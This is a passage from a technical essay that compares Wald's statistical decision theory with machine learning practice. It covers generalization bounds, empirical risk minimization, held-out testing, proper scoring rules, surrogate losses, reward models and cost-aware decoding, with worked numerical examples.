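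The bound is useless for large networks. Ignoring the small term in η, the margin depends only on n/h, and it falls below 1 only above about 2.7 examples per unit of capacity. A margin above 1 is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 100%. A margin below 0.1 requires more than 800 examples per unit. Capacity grows with the number of parameters, and in a deep network it can far exceed that number. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) notes that standard bounds on the error rate of deep networks often exceed 100%.

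Theorists have since found bounds that do not depend on the number of parameters. In the PAC-Bayes approach, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, the engineer chooses a probability distribution P₀ over parameters before seeing the data. Training then leads to another distribution, Q, and the guarantee is for a network whose parameters someone draws at random from Q. A standard form of the margin, at confidence 1 − δ, is

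√{ [KL(Q‖P₀) + ln(2√n/δ)] / 2n }

where KL(Q‖P₀) measures how far Q has moved from P₀. With 60,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a KL of 5,000, the margin is about 0.20, whether the network has a thousand parameters or a billion. P₀ is formally a prior, but it need not express anyone's beliefs, because the guarantee holds for any P₀ chosen in advance. A badly chosen P₀ only makes the margin wider. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses this freedom to get tighter bounds for prompts, the instructions given to a language model, from priors that capture some structure in the data.

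These bounds often hold only for an altered network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reviews results from 2017 to 2024. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained an informative bound for a small digit-reading network with random parameters. In 2024, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained one for a version of the language model Llama 2 with each parameter compressed to two bits, but that bound does not necessarily hold for the original model.

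The informative bounds can also be loose. *Sparse Semantic Dimension* derives its bound from the features active inside a language model instead of from its parameters. For GPT-2 Small, guessing the next token (a word or piece of a word) at random gives a loss of 15.6 bits. The measured loss is 7.4 bits and the bound is 14.8, so the guarantee is barely better than guessing. For the larger Gemma-2B, random guessing gives a loss of 18.0 bits, the measured loss is 6.4 and the bound is 13.6.

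### Two decision rules

Vapnik's guarantee concerns a procedure for selecting functions, while an engineer deploys one particular function. Both are decision rules in the general sense of a function from data to an action, and Haussler's habit of calling the network "the decision rule" makes them easy to confuse. A learning algorithm A maps a training sample S to a predictor. A predictor f maps an input to an output. Each has its own risk when the data come from a distribution P:

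- Predictor: R(f, P) = the expected loss of f on a new case from P
- Learning algorithm: R(A, P) = the expected value of R(A(S), P) over training samples S from P

*Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2021) points out that Wald's "loss" corresponds to the first quantity and his "risk" to the second. So if training is the decision, what machine learning researchers call risk is only the loss from one possible outcome of training.

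A smaller version of the operator's problem shows the difference. Suppose the machines have no alarm, and the operator uses a log of ten past machines to choose between two predictors, "always run" and "always stop". The losses are still 10 for running a faulty machine and 1 for stopping a sound one. Empirical risk minimization selects "always run" only if the log contains no faulty machines, because with one, the average loss is 1 for running and 0.9 for stopping.

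If 5% of machines are faulty, "always run" has a risk of 0.5 and "always stop" has a risk of 0.95. A log of ten machines contains no faults about 60% of the time, so the learning algorithm has a risk of 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.68. Its regret is 0.18, because an operator who knew the fault rate would always run and lose 0.5 on average. The algorithm's largest regret over all fault rates is about 0.19, at a rate near 4%.

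The minimax-regret procedure for this problem makes the same choice as empirical risk minimization unless the log contains exactly one fault, in which case it selects "always run" about 12% of the time. Its largest regret is about 0.17. Empirical risk minimization comes close to this standard even though it isn't designed to minimize the largest regret. Showing this requires a calculation over all logs and all fault rates.

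Engineers seldom do this calculation. They train on the one sample they have and test the resulting predictor on held-out cases. In the example, that test would give a figure near 0.5 or near 0.95, depending on the log, and neither figure is the risk of the learning algorithm.

### What became of each element

| Element | In Wald's theory | In empirical risk minimization |
|---|---|---|
| Loss function | States the decision maker's own costs | Kept as a formula; measures the discrepancy from a supervisor's answer |
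| State space | The states that the decision maker thinks possible | Every distribution of examples, provided that later cases follow the same one |
| Prior | Used if the decision maker has one | Dropped; the set of functions and penalties such as weight decay do part of its work |
| Admissibility | The first requirement of any rule | Not required, and sometimes violated |
| Choice criterion | Bayes, minimax or minimax regret, applied to procedures | Lowest average loss on one sample, applied to predictors |
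| Decision maker | One person, who has the costs, chooses the rule and acts | No single person has this role |

In a famous example, empirical risk minimization violates admissibility. Suppose a statistician estimates several unrelated averages, each from one noisy measurement, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. Empirical risk minimization uses each measurement as the estimate. In the 1950s Charles Stein discovered that this rule is inadmissible when there are three or more averages. The James–Stein estimator, which shrinks all the measurements towards a fixed point, has a lower expected loss whatever the true averages are. With ten averages and a noise variance of 1, the measurements alone give an expected loss of 10, while the James–Stein estimator's expected loss falls to 2 when the true averages all lie at the fixed point. Manski and Tetenov ask whether the James–Stein estimator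 is still better when one compares whole distributions of loss instead of means.

A weaker form of admissibility holds quite generally. Kur, Putterman and Rakhlin (2023), in *On the Variance, Admissibility, and Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization*, give a short proof of a theorem by Sourav Chatterjee about fitting a function to noisy data by least squares. The theorem assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that the set of functions is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Under these conditions, for any rival method, there is some true function for which the error of empirical risk minimization is at most a constant times the rival's. The constant in their proof is around 1,000, so the theorem rules out a rival with less than about a thousandth of the error for every true function, but not one with a tenth.

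Empirical risk minimization also does not always meet the minimax standard. Lucien Birgé and Pascal Massart showed in 1993 that for some very large sets of functions, its worst-case error shrinks more slowly as the sample grows than that of the best possible method. Kur and colleagues attribute any such shortfall to bias, a systematic error that remains after averaging over samples, rather than to sensitivity to the particular sample.

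The last row of the table matters most for whether a trained network is an agent. In machine learning, engineers choose the loss, an algorithm selects the predictor, and a user who may never have seen the loss acts on the output. It therefore isn't obvious which of them Wald's requirements for a decision maker apply to.

### The dispute over held-out data

The standard test of a predictor uses held-out data, which are examples not used in training. In K-fold cross-validation, engineers divide the data into K parts, train K times with a different part left out each time, and average the losses on the left-out parts. In the common task framework, competitors train on public data and a referee scores their predictors on secret data, as in Netflix's contest to predict how its users would rate films.

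Dominitz and Manski want Wald's theory to replace both practices. They would evaluate a learning method over all possible training samples, all the populations that might have produced them, and all the populations to which someone might apply the predictions. They consider the last of these especially important, since their approach requires the user to say how the future may differ from the past. A held-out test covers one sample and usually one population. They recommend minimax regret as the criterion, because a method with a small maximum regret is close to the best choice in every state.

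They also object that predictive accuracy is the wrong quantity, and give the example of a doctor choosing between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. If monitoring yields a welfare of 1 for a healthy patient and 0 for a sick one, and aggressive treatment yields 0.9 either way, treatment is better when the chance of illness exceeds 10%. For a patient with a 30% chance, monitoring has an expected welfare of 0.7, so choosing it lowers expected welfare by 0.2. If a quarter of possible training samples would lead the doctor to that choice, the expected regret is 0.05. For a patient with an 11% chance, the wrong choice lowers expected welfare by only 0.01. Dominitz and Manski would repeat this calculation for every probability of illness that the doctor thinks possible and report the largest regret. A held-out test counts correct predictions but doesn't measure how much welfare patients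 lose through the errors. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) adds that statisticians and economists, too, have usually treated prediction as a problem in itself rather than as a step towards a decision.

Much of what Dominitz and Manski ask for already exists in learning theory. Vapnik's bound can be stated before anyone sees the data, and it holds for every sample size and distribution. In the example with nine sensor readings and 10,000 examples, it implies with 95% confidence that the selected boundary's error rate is at most 0.19 above that of the best boundary, which is twice the margin of 0.094. This is close to an upper limit on maximum regret, except that the comparison is with the best function in the set, not the best possible action. Dominitz and Manski class empirical risk minimization as a branch of frequentist statistics, which judges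 methods by their performance over repeated samples. They object to the later habit of relying on test scores alone.

Held-out tests also have an advantage that Dominitz and Manski don't discuss. The predictor is fixed before the test, so the ordinary law of large numbers applies regardless of the predictor's capacity. If a network has an error rate of 3.3% on 2,007 postcode digits, that figure is accurate to within about 0.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. The advantage disappears if engineers try many networks on the same test and keep the best one, as with the 1,024 guessing rules. Dominitz and Manski raise a related worry, that researchers publish only their successful tests.

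Berger's objection to averaging over data that did not occur also applies to expected regret. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) points out that a guarantee on expected regret gives a policymaker no information about the recommendation the actual sample produces. The operator whose log contains no faults will run every machine. The 0.68 figure includes losses other logs would have caused, so a test of "always run" is more useful to this operator.

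Wald's criteria are also hard to compute. In the example with ten machines, the state of nature was a single number, the fault rate. With thousands of input variables, it is an entire distribution, and applying the criteria means searching over all such distributions and all procedures. Owhadi and Scovel (2018), in *Towards Machine Wald*, quote Wald's colleague Jacob Wolfowitz, who warned that a statistician hoping to apply the 1950 book to specific problems "is likely to be disappointed". They observe that decision theory defines an optimal rule without considering how hard it is to compute, while machine learning researchers since Valiant have sought both good performance and feasible computation.

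Economists are making progress on computing minimax rules for small problems. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) describes the burden of existing algorithms as "quite overwhelming" and approximates the solution by simulating a repeated game in which the decision maker and Nature each respond to the other's past moves. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) finds rules whose worst case is within a chosen distance of the optimum. In its example, a policymaker uses experimental data to decide whether to adopt a policy, and the search covers only rules that adopt the policy when the result passes a threshold.

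Dominitz and Manski's main example of the practice they oppose is a study by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, which used nearly 250,000 emergency visits and over 16,000 patient variables to predict blocked coronary arteries. Dominitz and Manski concede that nobody can currently apply Wald's theory to a problem of that size. A reviewer told them that machine learning, whatever its lack of rigour, had produced breakthroughs unimaginable 15 years earlier. They answered that the gains came from more data, faster computers and new methods such as deep networks, and that held-out testing had not directly contributed. This answer separates invention too sharply from evaluation, because engineers used held-out scores to decide which new methods to keep. Vapnik's case for structural risk minimization also rested partly on test errors in reading postcodes.

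Their strongest point is that neither Vapnik's bound nor an ordinary held-out test applies if the predictor is used on cases from a different distribution. Wald's theory can handle this, but only if someone lists the distributions that might occur, and the result is only as good as the list. Held-out data are therefore adequate for checking a finished predictor in a stable setting. Wald's kind of evaluation is worth the effort when someone must choose a procedure before collecting data, or has good reason to think the future will differ from the past in ways they can describe.

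### Why the mean?

Both sides of this dispute usually measure performance by average loss. Holland and Tanabe see no reason in principle for this restriction, and attribute it to technical convenience and historical precedent. They describe alternatives in which the designer chooses another feature of the loss distribution.

One alternative to the mean loss is the average of the worst losses, called conditional value at risk in finance. In the original machine problem with the alarm and a 5% chance of a fault, an operator who follows the alarm loses 10 in 1% of cases (missed faults), 1 in 9.5% (false alarms) and nothing in the rest. The mean is 0.195, but the average over the worst 5% of cases is (1 × 10 + 4 × 1)/5 = 2.8. Always stopping has a mean of 0.95 and a worst-5% average of 1. Always running has a mean of 0.5 and a worst-5% average of 10. Following the alarm therefore minimizes the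 mean, while always stopping minimizes the worst-5% average. If the average covers more than the worst 19.5% of cases, following the alarm is best again.

When every error has the same loss, say 1, the mean and the tail never rank two predictors in opposite orders. If a predictor's error rate p is below 5%, its average loss over the worst 5% of cases is p/0.05, which ranks predictors as p does. At error rates of 5% or more, that average is 1 for every predictor and can't distinguish them. Manski and Tetenov prove a parallel result for Wald's theory. When the loss can take only two values in each state, comparing whole distributions of loss eliminates the same rules as comparing means. Engineers who counted all errors alike, as Highleyman did, therefore had little reason to question the mean on these grounds.

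A predictor with a low average loss can still do much worse for some groups than for others. Suppose one predictor errs for 2% of a majority that makes up 90% of users and for 20% of the remaining minority, while another errs for 5% of each group. The first has the lower average error, 3.8% against 5%. The second is better under a worst-group criterion, which minimizes the largest of the groups' average losses. If the groups are unknown, designers can use distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the highest average loss over all distributions within some distance of the training distribution. Holland and Tanabe explain that if the distance is large enough, this also limits the loss of every group above a certain size.

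These criteria restore part of what empirical risk minimization dropped. The groups, or the nearby distributions, act as states of nature, and the designer applies Wald's minimax criterion to them. Dominitz and Manski accept the comparison but note that researchers in this area rarely say whether their set contains every distribution they consider possible. These researchers often start with a strong assumption and relax it only slightly.

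Abandoning the mean has drawbacks. A worst-5% average depends mainly on one example in twenty, so it takes more data to estimate and is sensitive to a few mislabelled cases. Replacing the mean with a quantile, such as the median, can also undermine Wald's other criteria. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) finds that even minimax regret can be uninformative for quantiles under some ways of collecting data.

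The best argument for the mean comes from expected-utility theory. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2 ducats if that happens on the first toss, with the prize doubling for each further toss. The expected payment is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the usefulness of the money instead of the amount, and he assumed that usefulness grows with the logarithm of the amount. On this view, an aversion to disasters belongs in the loss function. If the operator raises the loss for running a faulty machine from 10 to 100, following the alarm has a mean loss of 1.095 and always stopping still has 0.95, so the mean now favours stopping, as the worst-5% average did before. This defence works only if the loss function measures how bad each outcome is for someone, and a discrepancy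 from a supervisor's answer may not measure that.

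## What a training loss measures

Wald's loss function measures how bad each mistake is for the person making the decision. In machine learning, "loss" refers to at least four quantities, and only one of them measures how bad a mistake is for anyone.

| Quantity | Example | What lowering it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| A statement of someone's costs | 1 for stopping a sound machine, 10 for running a faulty one | Cheaper decisions for that person |
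| A proper scoring rule | Log loss or squared loss on a forecast probability | Forecasts closer to the true probabilities |
| A surrogate loss | A smooth curve in place of a count of errors | Fewer errors, under certain conditions |
| A steering term | Weight decay, label smoothing | Often, better results on new cases |

The same formula can belong in more than one row. An engineer may train a network on log loss to get probabilities from the network, or only because log loss is easier to minimize than the number of errors.

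Steering terms are furthest from Wald's meaning, because they pull the network away from the output that minimizes the rest of the loss. In the earlier one-parameter network, the loss (2w − 6)² is lowest at w = 3, where the output is the correct 6. Adding the weight-decay term w² moves the minimum to w = 2.4, where the output is 4.8. Engineers don't prefer 4.8 to 6, but they accept the distortion to reduce errors on new cases.

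Label smoothing distorts the labels instead. The engineer picks a small number ε, takes that share of the probability from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all m labels. A label with true probability p then has the target (1 − ε)p + ε/m. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) give an example with 100 labels and ε = 0.1, where the lowest loss comes from giving one label a probability of 0.901 and every other label 0.001, even if the first label is certain. In their translation experiments on ten language pairs, models trained with smoothing averaged 33.9 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, against 32.8 without smoothing.

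Label smoothing can mislead anyone who reads the outputs as probabilities. In the machine problem, the probability of a fault when the alarm is silent is about 1.2%, but with two labels and ε = 0.2, the smoothed target is 10.9%. An operator who treated 10.9% as the probability of a fault would stop machines that should keep running, as the next calculation shows.

### Fewest errors or lowest cost

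With a 5% fault rate, always running the machine is the wrong action in 5% of cases. Following the alarm is wrong in 10.5%, mostly because of false alarms. Always running the machine therefore has about half the error rate, but its average loss is 0.5 per case, compared with 0.195 for following the alarm.

The two standards differ in how probable a fault must be before the operator stops. If the probability of a fault is p, running has an expected loss of 10p and stopping has an expected loss of 1 − p. Stopping has the lower expected loss when p exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%. An alarm raises p to about 30%, so the operator should stop. An operator who minimizes errors stops only when p exceeds 1/2, which never happens here.

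*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) expresses the costs as a single number c, the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a missed fault. For the operator, c is 1/11. The paper shows that the best threshold is c if the forecasts are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the cases with a forecast of 30% turn out to be faults. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, corresponds to c = 1/2, which in criminal sentencing would make wrongful imprisonment as bad as wrongful release.

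Accuracy is still the usual standard for evaluating classifiers. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. At two of them, the machine learning conference ICML and the fairness conference FAccT, more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers reported accuracy.

### Proper scoring rules

An engineer who doesn't know the operator's costs can train a network to output the probability of a fault and let the operator choose the threshold. This requires a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability.

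Suppose the true probability of a fault is p and the network outputs q. Log loss is −ln q if a fault occurs and −ln(1 − q) if not. Its expected value is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

and the derivative with respect to q is (q − p)/[q(1 − q)]. The derivative is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the minimum is at q = p. Squared loss is (1 − q)² if a fault occurs and q² if not. Its expected value is

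p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is also lowest at q = p. In both cases the minimum is unique, which makes the rules strictly proper.

Absolute error, which is 1 − q if a fault occurs and q if not, does not have this property. Its expected value is p + (1 − 2p)q, which rises with q whenever p is below 1/2. After an alarm, when p is about 30%, a forecast of 0 therefore minimizes expected absolute error, and an operator who relied on that forecast would run every machine.

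Forecasting the true probability minimizes both expected log loss and expected squared loss, but the two losses penalize errors differently. Suppose a fault with a true probability of 1% is forecast at 0.1%, and another with a true probability of 50% is forecast at 49.1%. Both forecasts are 0.9 percentage points too low, so each error adds 0.000081 to the expected squared loss. But the error on the rare fault adds 0.0141 to the expected log loss, almost 90 times the 0.00016 added by the other error.

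Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, explain this difference with a result that goes back to the 1960s. Imagine many operators who all act on the same forecast but have different costs, each described by a value of c. Given the forecast q, an operator stops if q is at least c, and pays c for a false alarm or 1 − c for a missed fault. Every proper scoring rule with zero loss for a perfect forecast is a weighted sum of these operators' costs:

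loss(y, q) = ∫ cost_c(y, q) · w(c) dc

Here y is the outcome and w(c) is the weight on operators with cost ratio c. Squared loss gives every c between 0 and 1 the same weight. Log loss gives c the weight 1/[c(1 − c)], which is 4 at c = 1/2, about 12 at the operator's 1/11 and about 101 at c = 0.01. A proper scoring rule therefore includes the costs of many hypothetical operators, and an engineer who picks the rule also picks how to weight them.

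In 1971 Savage characterized proper scoring rules by the lowest expected loss attainable when an event has true probability p. For squared loss this minimum is p(1 − p), a concave curve. If a forecaster outputs q, the expected loss as a function of p is the tangent to this curve at q. The tangent lies above the curve everywhere else, so the forecaster's expected loss exceeds the minimum whenever p differs from q. Any concave curve yields a proper rule in the same way, so there are infinitely many proper rules.

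### Surrogates for the error rate

Gradient descent cannot minimize a count of errors directly, because a tiny change in a network's parameters usually changes none of its classifications, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Engineers therefore minimize a substitute, called a surrogate loss, and count the errors afterwards. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) says common machine learning algorithms do this, but that someone has to verify that a low surrogate loss also leads to few errors.

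Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when it does. In their setting the label y is +1 or −1, the function outputs a number f(x), and the prediction is the sign of that number. The product α = y·f(x), called the margin, is positive when the prediction is correct. A surrogate φ(α) replaces the step from 1 to 0 with a curve. Common choices are

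- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − α)
- the exponential loss, e^(−α)
- the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−α)), which is log loss in another notation.

A surrogate loss is classification-calibrated if, whenever one label is more probable than the other, any output with the wrong sign has a higher expected loss than the best output. If a surrogate meets this condition, any sequence of functions whose surrogate risk approaches the minimum also has an error rate that approaches the minimum, whatever the distribution of the data. If it does not, there are distributions for which this is false.

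For a convex surrogate, one whose curve never bends downwards, the test is whether φ has a single, negative slope at α = 0. All three examples pass. A curve that equals e^(−2α) for negative margins and e^(−α) for positive ones falls everywhere but fails the test because it has a kink at zero. For this curve, if the probability of the label +1 is between 1/3 and 2/3, the expected loss is lowest at an output of exactly 0, which doesn't indicate which label is more probable.

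Bartlett and colleagues also calculated how far a function's error rate can be above the minimum when its surrogate risk is above the minimum by a given amount. If its hinge risk is 0.01 above the minimum, its error rate is at most 0.01 above the minimum. For the exponential loss, the same excess risk allows an excess error rate of up to 0.14. These worst-case limits are tighter when few inputs have nearly even odds of either label.

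The theorem compares a function with every possible function, while a real network can compute only some of them. *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning* (2021) notes that earlier consistency results for surrogates all depend on the set of classifiers being correctly specified. Without this condition, minimizing a surrogate can select a poor classifier even when a much better one is available. Suppose 90% of machines are sound and have a sensor reading of 1, and the other 10% are faulty and have a reading of 10. A predictor outputs w times the reading, and a positive output means "sound". Any positive w misclassifies only the faulty machines, 10% of the total. But the faulty machines' large readings dominate the squared loss, which is lowest at w ≈ −0.009. That value misclassifies all the sound machines, 90% of the total. The hinge and logistic losses also lead to a negative w, even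 though both are classification-calibrated.

Even a surrogate that works perfectly minimizes only the error rate. The expected hinge loss is lowest when the output equals the more probable label, coded as +1 or −1. In the operator's problem, a fault is never the more probable state, so training on the hinge loss leads to always running, which is the expensive rule. *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (Ramaswamy and Agarwal, 2014) extends calibration theory from error rates to any table of costs, which the engineer must supply.

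### Exchanging one loss for another

Most classification networks train on cross-entropy, which is log loss for two or more classes. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, tested whether this preference is justified. They trained ten kinds of network on standard language, speech and image datasets, using both cross-entropy and squared loss, and averaged five runs from different random starting parameters. For squared loss, they kept the settings that other researchers had tuned for cross-entropy, apart from a higher learning rate and two changes described below.

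Squared loss was as accurate as cross-entropy or more so in 22 of 28 tasks, including 12 of 14 in language and 7 of 8 in speech. The differences were mostly small. In one of the larger ones, a network that judges whether two sentences mean the same was right 73.2% of the time with squared loss and 69.4% with cross-entropy. On the Librispeech audiobooks, one network's word error rate was 9.8% with squared loss and 10.6% with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy's clearest advantage was with EfficientNet, an image network, which classified 77.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly with cross-entropy and 74.6% with squared loss. Results also varied less between runs with squared loss in 21 of the 28 tasks.

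Engineers can change a training loss for technical reasons while keeping the same goal. If the loss measured how bad each mistake was, changing it would change the goal and require a reason that concerned the users. Hui and Belkin changed the loss but kept accuracy as the goal, and they recommend considering the choice of loss alongside technical settings when selecting a model. Flores and colleagues likewise report that practitioners choose squared error and log loss largely because they are differentiable.

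Hui and Belkin measured accuracy but not calibration, so their experiment does not show that the two losses are interchangeable for someone who needs probabilities. For squared loss they also removed softmax, the final step that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. In tasks with 1,000 classes they changed the target for the correct class from 1 to 30 and multiplied that class's part of the loss by 15. The output that minimizes the expected loss for a class with probability p is then 450p/(1 + 14p), or about 28 for p = 0.5 and 19 for p = 0.1. The most probable class still has the largest output, so these changes do not reduce accuracy, but anyone who wants probabilities has to invert the formula first.

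Language models are a harder test because they need a whole distribution over possible next tokens. Shao and colleagues explain why nearly all of them have been trained with log loss. It is the only proper scoring rule, apart from changes of scale and constants, that depends solely on the probability assigned to what occurred. Other rules need the probability of every alternative, and there are far too many possible sentences to compute them all. Shao and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring one token at a time, so that the alternatives are just the entries in the vocabulary.

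Log loss did best for translation and summarization models trained from scratch, though switching to another rule late in training helped. When the language model LLaMA-7B was adapted to follow instructions using 52,000 examples, its BLEU score for English-to-German translation was 25.4 with log loss, 29.2 with squared loss and 29.1 with the spherical score, another strictly proper rule. On open-ended questions, log loss was better for writing and role play. In a smaller translation model, switching to squared loss improved the translations but made the model's log loss considerably worse. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) extends squared scoring to language models that work with continuous vectors.

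In theory, all these rules have the same minimum, the true distribution. The results differ because no network reaches it. Short of the minimum, the rules trade off the network's errors differently, and gradient descent takes a different path under each. A network's training loss therefore affects which mistakes remain, but it is weak evidence of what its makers or users value.

### The loss behind reward models

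Developers of chatbots cannot write down a formula for how good an answer is, so they often ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt. They then train a second network, a reward model, to predict the choices. For a prompt x the reward model gives each answer a number r. If the rater preferred answer a to answer b, the loss is

−ln σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the difference between the two numbers into a probability that a rater prefers *a*. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed this model of comparisons in 1952. The training loss is log loss on the predicted choice, which makes it a proper scoring rule for forecasts of what raters will prefer.

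In the next stage of training, the developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers with a high average r, usually minus a steering term that penalizes moving too far from the original chatbot. The average of r now plays the role that expected utility plays in Savage's theory, although the values of r came from a forecasting task. Several further conditions would have to hold for r to be a utility.

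The raters' choices must fit the formula. If raters prefer a to b 73% of the time and b to c 73% of the time, the two reward differences are about 1 each and add up to about 2, so the reward model must predict that raters prefer a to c 88% of the time. If the true figure is 60%, or if most raters prefer c to a, no assignment of rewards fits all three comparisons.

For r to measure value, the consistency of raters' choices must also reflect how much is at stake. Suppose 98% of raters prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one. The difference in r is then ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9. If raters split evenly between two pieces of medical advice, the difference is 0, even if each half thinks the other half's choice is dangerous. In one model from economics, consistency does measure value. Each rater perceives the true utility of an answer plus a random error, and the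 errors follow the same Gumbel distribution in every comparison. Under that assumption, r is the utility, apart from its unit and zero point. This is a strong assumption to make about both trivial and grave questions, and an even stronger one when the raters have different values.

A utility must also rank gambles by their averages. Suppose r is 0 for a poor answer, 1 for a fair one and 3 for an excellent one. A chatbot that gives poor and excellent answers equally often averages 1.5, so training favours it over a chatbot whose answers are always fair. The raters compared only single answers, not gambles like this one, and many of them might prefer the reliable chatbot.

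Finally, Savage assigned utilities to consequences, but raters see only text. A rater who prefers a confident answer about a drug doesn't learn what happened to the patient who took it. The reward model's scores also can't be compared between prompts, because adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the differences between them, and therefore the loss, unchanged. A reward model's output is therefore a forecast of raters' choices on a particular scale, and it is a utility only to the extent that these conditions hold. A later section discusses whether the chatbot itself comes to pursue a high r.

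### Is the choice of loss a value judgement?

Vapnik's theory takes the loss function as given. In the slides of a much later talk, Vapnik, in *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning*, puts "How to choose loss function" first among four questions whose answers would complete learning theory. He regards the talk as answering them for pattern recognition. The usual approach, in his account, replaces the error rate with squared loss, whose minimizer is the probability of the label, and then classifies by whether the probability exceeds 0.5. His own replacement multiplies the errors on each pair of examples and weights the product by how close the two examples are:

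Σᵢⱼ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) v(xᵢ, xⱼ)

With this loss and extra constraints on the function, the error rate in predicting diabetes fell from 25.9% to 22.7%. Results also improved on three other datasets.

Vapnik answers the question of which formula best estimates the true probabilities from few examples. His loss can hardly describe how bad each error is, because it doesn't assign losses to individual examples. The threshold of 0.5 still treats a missed case of diabetes as exactly as bad as a false alarm. As Wald recognized, there is no mathematical reason to think the two are equally bad.

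The philosopher of science Richard Rudner argued more generally in 1953 that evidence never settles a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough. That depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, applies this argument to public policy, where decisions under uncertainty need both knowledge and values. He cites the economist Paul Samuelson, who held that society should supply the values and economists should work out what follows from them.

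Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others decide. Proper scoring rules put this proposal into practice, since the engineer supplies the forecast and the operator supplies the threshold of 1/11. If the network's probabilities were exact, the engineer would have no value judgement to make, because every strictly proper rule would lead to the same forecasts. When the forecasts are inexact, the engineer must decide which inaccuracies to tolerate, and the weights w(c) show that this is a decision about whose costs count for more. Jeffrey's proposal therefore reduces the engineer's part in the value judgement but does not remove it.

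Some evaluation methods instead hide the judgement of how bad each kind of error is. Medical researchers often use the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Computing it requires no choice of threshold, but the statistician David Hand showed in 2009, as Flores and colleagues report, that for calibrated forecasts the AUC amounts to an average loss over many thresholds, with weights that depend on the distribution of the model's own scores. Comparing two models by AUC on the same patients therefore weighs a missed cancer differently for each model, using weights that no doctor or patient chose.

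### Where costs come back in

The simplest way to bring how bad each error is back into the decision is to use it to set the threshold, as Chow's circuits did in 1957. Doctors do this when they recommend the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer exceeds a certain level. A threshold of 2% implies that leaving a woman who will develop cancer untreated is 49 times as bad as treating one who will not. Thresholds in guidelines range from 1.66% to 3%, which imply ratios from about 59 to 32.

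Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss over only the plausible range of thresholds. They compared four models on data from a US breast cancer screening consortium: two logistic regressions, a standard ensemble of small decision trees, and a version of that ensemble adjusted to a 2% threshold during training. By ordinary log loss, the adjusted model was the worst, at 0.193 against about 0.155 for the others. Within the range from 1.66% to 3%, it was the best, at 0.0123 against 0.0153. Ordinary log loss gave weight to thresholds that no guideline recommends, so models that were less useful to these patients scored better. This is one dataset, but it shows that the weights in a proper scoring rule can change which model to choose in practice.

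Engineers can also build the costs into training by weighting the examples. If they multiply the log loss on faulty machines by 10, the best output for a machine with fault probability p becomes 10p/(10p + 1 − p). This equals 1/2 when p is 1/11, so the usual threshold of one half now minimizes expected cost.

For language models, costs return when the model selects its output. The obvious choice is the most probable text, which is the right one if every text other than the correct one is equally bad. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead picks the text with the lowest expected loss under the model's own probabilities:

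choose the a that minimizes Σ_y P(y | x) · L(y, a)

Suppose a translation model assigns a probability of 30% to "run the machine" and 28%, 22% and 20% to three wordings of "stop the machine". The most probable text is "run the machine". Let the loss be 1 for the wrong meaning and 0.1 for a different wording of the right one. "Run the machine" then has an expected loss of 0.7, while the 28% wording has 0.3 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.1, or about 0.34. Minimum Bayes risk decoding selects the 28% wording because its expected loss is lowest. In practice, it is impossible to sum over all texts, so the computer draws several texts from the model and picks the one closest, on average, to the rest.

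This is Wald's Bayes decision rule, with the model's distribution as the probabilities. In 2022 Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google measured closeness with BLEURT, a network trained to predict human ratings of translations. Human raters judged the selected translations significantly better than those found by the standard search for probable text, even though the model gave the selected ones much lower probabilities. The loss is again an approximation, since BLEURT only predicts what raters would say, and raters are not the people who will act on the translation.

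Decision-focused learning trains a network on the results of the decisions made from its predictions. Suppose a network predicts the travel times on two routes, and a driver takes the one with the shorter prediction. The true times are 20 and 25 minutes. If the network predicts 24 and 23, the total squared error is 20, but the driver takes the slower route and loses 5 minutes. If it predicts 10 and 15, the total squared error is 200, but the driver takes the faster route and loses no time. The method trains the network on the minutes lost, which is Savage's regret applied to a single case.

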